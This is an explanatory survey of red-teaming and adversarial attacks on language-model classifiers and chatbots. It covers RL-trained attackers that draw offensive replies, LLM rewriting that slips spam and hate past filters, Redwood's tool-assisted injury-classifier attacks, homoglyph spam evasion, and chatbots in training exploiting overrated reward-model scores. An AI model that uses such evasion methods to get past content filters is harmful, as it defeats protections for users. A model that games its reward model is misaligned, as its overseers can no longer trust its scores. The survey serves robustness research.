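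The classifier labelled 18,444 of the replies to the sampled questions (3.7%) as offensive. Few-shot selection raised the rate while keeping the questions about as varied. Supervised training reached a similar rate with less variety. With the weakest penalty tested, questions from reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to repeatedly ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question worked well.

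### Why success reduces variety

This repetition follows from the goal. Suppose an attacker can ask about three topics, which draw offensive replies 50%, 20% and 5% of the time (the numbers are invented). If it asks about topic i with probability pᵢ, and that topic succeeds at rate sᵢ, its overall success rate is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃.

Asking about all three topics equally often succeeds 25% of the time, while asking only about the most successful topic succeeds 50% of the time, and no mixture can do better. An attacker rewarded only for success should therefore end up repeating itself. The penalty in reinforcement learning counters this by reducing the attacker's reward when it abandons the other topics. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied, and about as likely to draw offensive replies, as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier study.

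The right balance depends on what the researcher wants to know. In 1,000 questions, sampling would produce about 37 offensive replies on many subjects, while reinforcement learning would produce over 400, probably mostly on one subject. The higher number better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker needs only one reliable weakness. But a developer looking for faults to fix would learn more from the 37, because fixing the chatbot's answers about invisibility might remove most of the 400 failures without fixing those on other subjects.

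People and models also tend to find different faults. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the sampled ones. Sampling was therefore better at finding innocent questions that drew offensive replies, which matter more to ordinary users. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the human data.

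The count of offensive replies is less reliable than the count of errors in Adversarial NLI, because a classifier judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, about 9,800 of the 18,444 flagged replies would be harmless. One published reply in the "invisibility" group says that being invisible would be useful for spying on people, and readers might disagree about whether that is offensive. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it rewards anything that raises the classifier's score, even when the score is wrong.

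A simpler check avoids this difficulty for some kinds of failure. To find leaked training data, Perez and colleagues used a program that searched the model's replies for 13 consecutive words from a training document. It found 1,709 matching replies to the sampled questions, and these matches are hard to dispute.

### Language models that rewrite whole texts

The studies by Nie, Ren and Perez and their colleagues let attackers write new texts with new meanings. Two recent studies, *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) and a human–model comparison from October 2026, let attackers replace every sentence of an existing text but require them to keep its meaning.

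The 2025 attack rewrites spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and fake news so that a language model used as a filter will accept them. The attacker sees only the filter's answer and can retry up to eight times. The more elaborate version of the attack splits the work among several language models, while the simpler version gives most of it to one. Against GPT-4o, the elaborate version succeeded on 47% to 97% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and the simpler one on 25% to 92%. An earlier attack based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded on at most 1.2%.

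Those success rates probably include many texts that had become harmless. A language model scored whether each rewrite kept its meaning. When the researchers read some of the rewrites, they found that hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive. Spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, although a real spammer could put those back. Some fake news rewrites added fictional scenarios but still received high similarity scores.

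The researchers also report that texts rewritten with GPT-4o fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time. They take this as a sign that the attack works on unfamiliar models. But several classifiers would also accept a comment if the rewrite had removed the abuse. People would need to label whether the rewritten comments are still abusive.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by people and by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on a classifier meant to tell true accounts of personal events from invented ones. The attackers had to make a true account look invented or an invented one look true, while preserving its meaning and keeping its length within 20 words of the original. They had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's confidence after each.

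| Goal | Success rate, people | Success rate, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented account look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true account look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were equally good at making true accounts look false and false accounts look true, while Llama succeeded only at the second. Whichever it was asked to do, it mostly changed the text in ways the classifier treated as truthful. Much of this may be its normal style. When the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase invented accounts, without mentioning deception, 35.4% passed as true on the first try. When they asked it to make the accounts look true, 53.8% did. A user could therefore get a fair number of false accounts past this classifier without trying to fool it.

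The true label is unusual here because it depends on whether the events happened, which a reader can't tell from the text. A faithful paraphrase of an invented story is still invented, but adding a false detail to make a true account look invented makes it partly false. Pfründer and colleagues asked 349 other people whether the rewrites fitted a three-sentence summary of the original, and dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. They dropped none of Llama's on these grounds. Comparing a rewrite with such a short summary would catch a change of story but could miss a false detail.

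The study's main comparison also used only one target classifier and one attacking model, and other models might have different weaknesses. The study does show that an attacker's overall success rate can hide a complete weakness in one direction.

### Cost, variety, naturalness and labels

| Approach | Cost | Variety | Naturalness | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People writing new sentences (Nie and colleagues) | About $1 per example | High, especially over many rounds | Readable, but written to fool a model | High, because other people confirm each test example |
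| Trained generator (Ren and colleagues) | One to three hours of training, then a fraction of a second per text | Moderate, with many near-repeats | Uneven | Low, with about a quarter invalid |
| Sampled questions (Perez and colleagues) | Computing time only | High | Fluent, ordinary questions | Depends on the classifier that judges replies |
| Questions from reinforcement learning (Perez and colleagues) | Computing time, including extra training | Low unless the penalty is strong | Fluent but repetitive | Depends on the same classifier, whose mistakes the attack can exploit |
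| Rewriting by language models (*From Insight to Exploit*) | 1.5 to 7 cents per text with GPT-4o | Limited by the original texts | Fluent | Uncertain, because a model checks the meaning |
| Rewriting by people (Pfründer and colleagues) | About £3.90 per text | Limited by the original texts | Mostly natural | Fairly high, though the check could miss details |

The dollar figure for people comes from Kiela and colleagues, who compare it with 50 to 64 cents for ordinary examples of the same kind. The cost in pounds is an estimate based on the median time of 26 minutes and hourly pay of £9.

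Fluent attacks are also harder to filter out. In the 2025 study, a detector that looked for unnatural text, set to allow 1% false alarms, missed at least 94% of GPT-4o's successful rewrites. Such a detector would be much more likely to catch gibberish like AddAny's.

The elaborate version of that attack cost 7 cents per text and the simpler one 1.5 cents. Based on average success rates across the five datasets, each apparent success cost about 10 cents with the elaborate version and 2.5 cents with the simpler one. An attacker with plenty of texts to choose from would do better with the simpler version.

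Checking a rewrite can now cost more than producing it. In the 2026 comparison, readers took about a minute to judge each text and were paid roughly 14 pence for it. Each rewrite had three readers on average, so checking it cost about 43 pence, several times the cost of even the elaborate attack. Checking only the rewrites that seem to have caused an error saves little money when an attack succeeds this often.

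## Does training on freely written attacks make a classifier reliable?

Adversarial training means attacking a model, labeling the attacks correctly, and training the model on them. In the earlier examples, it worked best against the attacks used in training. A translation system trained on scrambled words still failed on keyboard typos, and Jia and Liang's retrained model failed again when the misleading sentence was moved to the start of the paragraph.

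In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier on attacks by people who could write anything, then measured how long attackers needed to fool it. Attackers needed about twice as long as before the training. Readers disagreed about how much of an achievement this was, and the team later decided that it had oversold the result.

### The story-completion task

In the Redwood system, a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that somebody is injured in the new sentence. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model writes another.

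An injury is any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The new sentence has to introduce the injury or reveal that an earlier one was worse than it seemed. The team chose injuries arbitrarily, wanting a simple kind of failure that ordinary people could recognise, to stand in for a catastrophic action by a future AI system. On the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said they had hoped the system would never write an injury, "no matter what inputs it's given".

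Attackers could write both the opening and the new sentence, with some encouragement to use coherent English. The team did not limit them to sentences that the language model was likely to write, partly because enforcing a limit would have been technically difficult and would have slowed the attackers down. The main reason was that a future AI system might deliberately look for text that gets past its filter, so the team wanted to find all the classifier's weaknesses, including those that the current language model would never exploit.

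Paid labellers read every text and judged whether it was injurious, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". For training, the team counted "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

### Three rounds of attacks

The first classifier learned from ordinary story excerpts, which the team had selected to include more injuries than usual. Three rounds of attacks then produced more training data:

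| Source | Texts for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| People alone | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| People with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote texts on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if they thought it was injurious and the classifier put the probability of that below 5%.

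In the second round, GPT-3 reworded the texts from the first round. For each text, the team kept 5 to 10 versions that the classifier accepted. This was cheap, but labellers judged only about a fifth of the versions injurious. The rest were not successful attacks, but they could still help train the classifier to recognise harmless text.

In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious excerpts with a tool that used the gradient to find and highlight the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Clicking on a word listed replacements that would fit in its place, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

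Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one such session, which lasted 23 minutes. The excerpt was about searching for a survivor among a hundred bodies, and the classifier initially gave it a 67% chance of being injurious. Several rounds of suggested replacements lowered this to 0.2%. Twice, the writer's own edits raised the score, once from 0.6% to 7.2%, and the tool then lowered it again.

To see what each round contributed, the team trained four classifiers. The first was trained only on ordinary stories, and each later one was trained on one more round of attacks than the one before. The team removed an ordinary excerpt for every attack it added, so all four classifiers were trained on the same number of texts, and any improvement came from the kind of text rather than the amount. In the last classifier's training data, 11% of the texts came from attacks.

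### Time per failure

An attack success rate needs a fixed number of attempts, but an attacker who can write anything can also keep trying. Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured effort:

time per failure = total time spent attacking ÷ number of confirmed failures.

They hired contractors to attack all four classifiers. Each contractor worked on a randomly chosen classifier each day, without knowing which. Two other people labelled each result, and a third settled any disagreement.

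Finding a failure with the tool took 13 minutes when the classifier was trained only on stories and 26 minutes when it was trained on all three rounds. Without the tool, it took 20 and 44 minutes, respectively.

These times depend on who is attacking and how. In an earlier, informal test, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it, which suggested a tenfold speedup. The fuller comparison found a speedup of only 1.5 to 1.7 times.

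The team estimated that a failure that takes 13 minutes to find costs about $8, so one that takes 26 minutes would cost about $16. At that rate, an attacker with $1,000 could expect to find about 60 failures instead of 125.

### Mild and severe failures

Time per failure counts all failures equally, but most of the contractors' attacks described mild or indirect injuries. In one, a man steps back during a practice sword fight and glares at his trouser leg as the cloth darkens from inside, and the reader has to work out that he is bleeding.

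The instructions told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury hard to notice. Early in the third round, labellers called 40% of the submissions injurious and were unsure about 30%. After the contractors received feedback, labellers called 70% injurious and were unsure about 20%. In the final test, labellers could not answer "unsure" because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so some borderline texts probably counted as failures.

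Contractors also tended to write more borderline texts when the classifier was harder to fool. The failures that took 26 minutes to find may therefore be milder than those that took 13. If so, the time needed to find an equally severe failure more than doubled.

Severe failures still occurred. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers wrote a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the classifier accepted it. After the paper came out, the team took about 40 minutes to find a similar passage, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious. These are only two examples, written by people who knew the system well, but neither is borderline.

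### Old attacks on new classifiers

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks that contractors had written against the other classifiers. They measured the false negative rate, the share of injurious texts that a classifier accepts. This rate is always 100% for attacks written against the classifier itself, because the tool let contractors submit only texts that the classifier had accepted.

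On the other attacks, each classifier had a lower false negative rate than the one before. The final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier versions, and the attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions. Training had apparently fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

Old attacks are a much easier test than a new attacker. One reader reported that GPT-3 recognised one of the severe failures as injurious when asked to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the text had been written to fool a different model. They cared about how easily somebody could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself.

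*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which Ziegler published a few months later under his username, dmz (2022), raised doubts about what the classifier had learned. The classifier gave over 99% of the tool-assisted texts held back from training less than a 50% chance of being injurious, although labellers had called most such texts injurious. It still rejected nearly all the injurious ones, because it had learned to score them just high enough to pass the rejection threshold, which was about 0.2%.

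One explanation is that the contractors' texts had a recognisable style. dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag text in that style. An attacker who wrote differently might then find the final classifier no harder to fool than the first. More rounds of training could have helped, because the contractors would have had to change their style to keep fooling it.

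### Ordinary stories and a strict threshold

For a test on ordinary text, the team collected 100,033 new excerpts without selecting for injuries. Labellers called 2,447 of them injurious.

| Classifier trained on | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless sentences rejected | Estimated share of the system's output that is injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% |
| Stories and first round | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% |
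| Stories and first two rounds | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% |
| Stories and all three rounds | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% |

The last column estimates how often the whole system would output an injury. This requires a correction, because the system keeps trying until the classifier accepts a sentence. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in ten sentences after a violent opening. That opening will contribute few accepted sentences to the test set, but in use it will nearly always lead to one. So the team gave each accepted sentence the weight

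w = 1 ÷ (share of sentences accepted after that opening),

and divided the total weight of the injurious ones by the total weight of all of them.

The differences in the table are far too small to rank the classifiers. A classifier that missed two injuries in this test could easily miss none or six in another of the same size. By a rough calculation, a test would need around two million labelled excerpts to reliably detect a halving of the failure rate.

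The low failure rates come mostly from the strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious, so they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. About 91% of the sentences the final classifier rejected in this test were harmless.

This drawback hardly matters for writing stories, because the language model can write another sentence when the filter rejects one. Raters compared the final system's sentences with unfiltered ones and preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half, so the filter had almost no effect on quality. The system found no acceptable sentence in 100 tries for 13 of 5,000 openings, compared with 4 openings for the classifier trained only on stories.

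Other filters can't use such a threshold. A spam filter that rejected a quarter of legitimate messages would be useless, since it has no way to get a replacement from the sender. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a text-message filter that wrongly flags only 0.82% of legitimate messages. Even so, if 5% of messages are spam, about one in seven of those it flags will be legitimate.

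### Why random tests miss what attackers find

A test on random text measures

failure rate = Σ p(x) · [f(x) ≠ o(x)].

The square bracket is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and p(x) is the probability that x turns up in ordinary use. An input that almost never turns up adds almost nothing to the total, even if the model gets it wrong, but an attacker can choose that input every time.

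In the Redwood tests, the classifier trained only on stories would let through about one injury in every 33,000 sentences, yet contractors without the tool could find a failure in 20 minutes. The team estimated that finding a failure by labelling random sentences would cost about $10,000, compared with $8 for an attack with the tool. One reader objected that this comparison flattered the tool, since people without it would also do much better than random sampling. At the same hourly rate, a failure that took 20 minutes to find would cost about $12, so nearly all of the saving comes from searching for failures deliberately.

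The random test also could not detect the effect of adversarial training. The first and last classifiers each missed two injuries, although the last took twice as long to fool.

The same thing happened with spam. Salman and colleagues trained a version of BERT to detect spam, without adversarial training. It caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a newer collection not used in training. When they replaced letters in spam messages from their own test set with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, it caught only 41.3%.

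### Is a doubling enough?

One reader of the team's first announcement had hoped for a much larger improvement. He wanted a classifier that people could not fool unaided and would find very difficult to fool even with good tools. A doubling could be useful if more doublings followed, but he expected the first to be the easiest.

The time an attacker needs to find one failure would have to double about 13 times to grow from 13 minutes to a full working year.

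A member of the team replied that he had also hoped for more. He still thought the classifier was robust by the standards of machine learning, since most models are trivial to fool. He guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. The later figure of 44 minutes is much lower, but it includes many borderline failures, so it doesn't show whether his guess was right. He thought the project had made more progress on attacking classifiers than on defending them. He added that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were few for a classifier with 304 million parameters, and he expected larger models to learn more from each example.

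In September 2022, dmz wrote that the team's first post had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. But random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not made those failures any rarer, and severe failures remained.

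The team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because it thought several of its own choices might explain the result:

- **Borderline examples.** The classifier had trained mostly on mild injuries, so it was unsurprising that it still missed some severe ones.
- **Too few updates.** The team retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Many contractors found a simple trick that worked and kept using it.
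- **A small model.** It was too small to learn much from a few thousand attacks.
- **The wrong kind of failure.** The classifier could accept an injury simply because it had not understood the story. A larger model would do better, but this would reveal little about how to stop a capable AI system from doing something harmful that it fully understands.

A later critique of Redwood argued that the failure was unsurprising, since researchers had spent almost a decade trying and failing to defend models against adversarial inputs, and that unrestricted attacks were an unusually hard place to start. An adviser to the project replied that the problem had been worth trying, but that the team had gone about it badly by taking on two ambitious goals at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that only people could judge. The team then tried simpler tasks that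 a program could check, but stopped after several months because progress was slower than hoped.

The adviser's second point is persuasive. Much of the uncertainty about the Redwood result comes from borderline injuries and disputed labels, which a task with clear answers would have avoided, although the attackers would have been no less inventive.

### Does the training carry over to new kinds of attack?

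The Redwood contractors attacked the final classifier with the same tool they had used to produce much of its training data. Some more recent studies train a model on certain kinds of attack and test it on others. Most of these attacks are more limited than free writing, but the studies show how much training on one kind of attack can help against another.

Salman and colleagues retrained their spam filter on two kinds of altered message, one with extra visible characters and the other with invisible ones. They then tested it on seven other kinds of alteration and compared it with a filter trained on all nine. These are the shares of altered spam that each filter caught, for three of the seven:

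| Alteration | No adversarial training | Trained on two other kinds | Trained on all nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spacing | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that training carries over almost completely to similar attacks but much less well to different ones. The filter trained on two kinds of alteration was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the one trained on all nine when tested on the five alterations most like those in its training, but 19.8 points behind when tested on letters from other alphabets.

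But the original filter already caught at least 94% of messages with the similar alterations, so the gap could not have been large. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. The filter gained about two thirds of the possible improvement against letters from other alphabets (38 of 58 points), but only half of the possible 4.6 points against changed spacing. The training therefore helped a good deal against the unfamiliar attack, but the filter still lets through one altered message in five, so a spammer can easily beat it.

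Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a larger difference between attacks that edit a text and attacks that add to it. One of their targets was a reranker, a model that sorts search results by how relevant they are to a query. In the editing attacks, a program changed an irrelevant passage step by step until the passage ranked first or the program reached 512 steps. The average number of steps measures how much effort an attack took, as the contractors' minutes did. In the adding attack, the program inserted an unrelated sentence into a highly relevant passage, and succeeded if the passage's score went up.

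| Reranker trained on | Steps needed, random typos and word changes | Steps needed, token swaps guided by the gradient | Success rate, unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Typos and word changes | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Added text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| A combination | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on one kind of edit also made attacks that used the other kind harder. Neither helped against added sentences, and training on added text made attacks that used either kind of edit slightly easier. Combining all of these, along with small changes to the numbers that represent each token, protected against every attack in the table. The reranker's average score on ordinary search tests also rose, from 61.5 to 62.4.

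The combined training helped against edits, but most of these attacks still succeeded. The program got an irrelevant passage to the top of the results 81% of the time with typos and word changes, and 95% of the time with token swaps. Tamber and colleagues allowed a very long search because models look more robust than they are when the attacker has to give up early. Some of these successes may not be errors by the model, since hundreds of edits could make a passage relevant to the query. Adding an unrelated sentence is much less likely to do that.

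The near-perfect result against added sentences may also depend on how the sentences were inserted. The test sentences were new to the model, but they were inserted in the same ways as in training. A different way might still work, as it did for Jia and Liang.

The pattern differed for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Training a reward model on attacks that add text also made it harder to fool with edits. Attacks using typos and word changes then took an average of 163 steps, up from 98. How well adversarial training carries over to other kinds of attack therefore depends partly on the model and its task.

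Reward models also face something close to an unrestricted attacker. A chatbot in training can write anything, and the training reinforces whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an ordinary reward model and other copies with reward models that had gone through the combined training. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the other copies' answers about 46% of the time and the first copy's answers 39% to 43% of the time, and the rest were ties. So training on simple, automatic attacks seems to have helped somewhat against free writing. The evidence is indirect, because the judge compared the answers' quality and did not count how often the chatbots had exploited the reward model.

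*destroR* (2025) has more encouraging results for attacks that resemble each other. It tested classifiers for Bangla text and reports that training on one meaning-preserving attack also lowered the success of others. However, the test did not yet include classifiers without adversarial training, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The choice of model also mattered. BAE, the gap-filling attack mentioned earlier, succeeded 40.2% of the time against the most robust model and 64.2% of the time against a weaker one, though both had adversarial training.

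### Will larger models favour the defender?

The Redwood team expected larger models to learn more from each attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tasks were classification, such as spotting spam or judging film reviews. The attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text. The researchers assumed that the added tokens didn't change the correct label. This was certain for two of the tasks, and they checked a sample of texts for the others.

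They measured effort in computing power instead of minutes. For each model, they calculated how much computing the attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate, and how this grew as the defender spent more on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

A ∝ Dˢ,

where A is the attacker's computing, D is the defender's, and the exponent s shows who benefits as both spend more. If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending doubles what the attacker needs. If s is 0.5, doubling the defender's spending raises the attacker's costs by only 41%, and an attacker who also doubles will succeed more often than before.

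In every model studied, s was below 1, so the attacker had the advantage. Each round of adversarial training made attacks take more effort, but the attacker could catch up with less effort than the defender had put in.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

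Model size helped more once adversarial training began. As the Redwood team had predicted, larger models needed fewer attacks to become equally robust, although training on each attack took more compute. They were also often better at resisting kinds of attack they had not trained on. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from models of up to 14 billion parameters and attacks that add a few tokens. A person who can rewrite the whole text has many more options.
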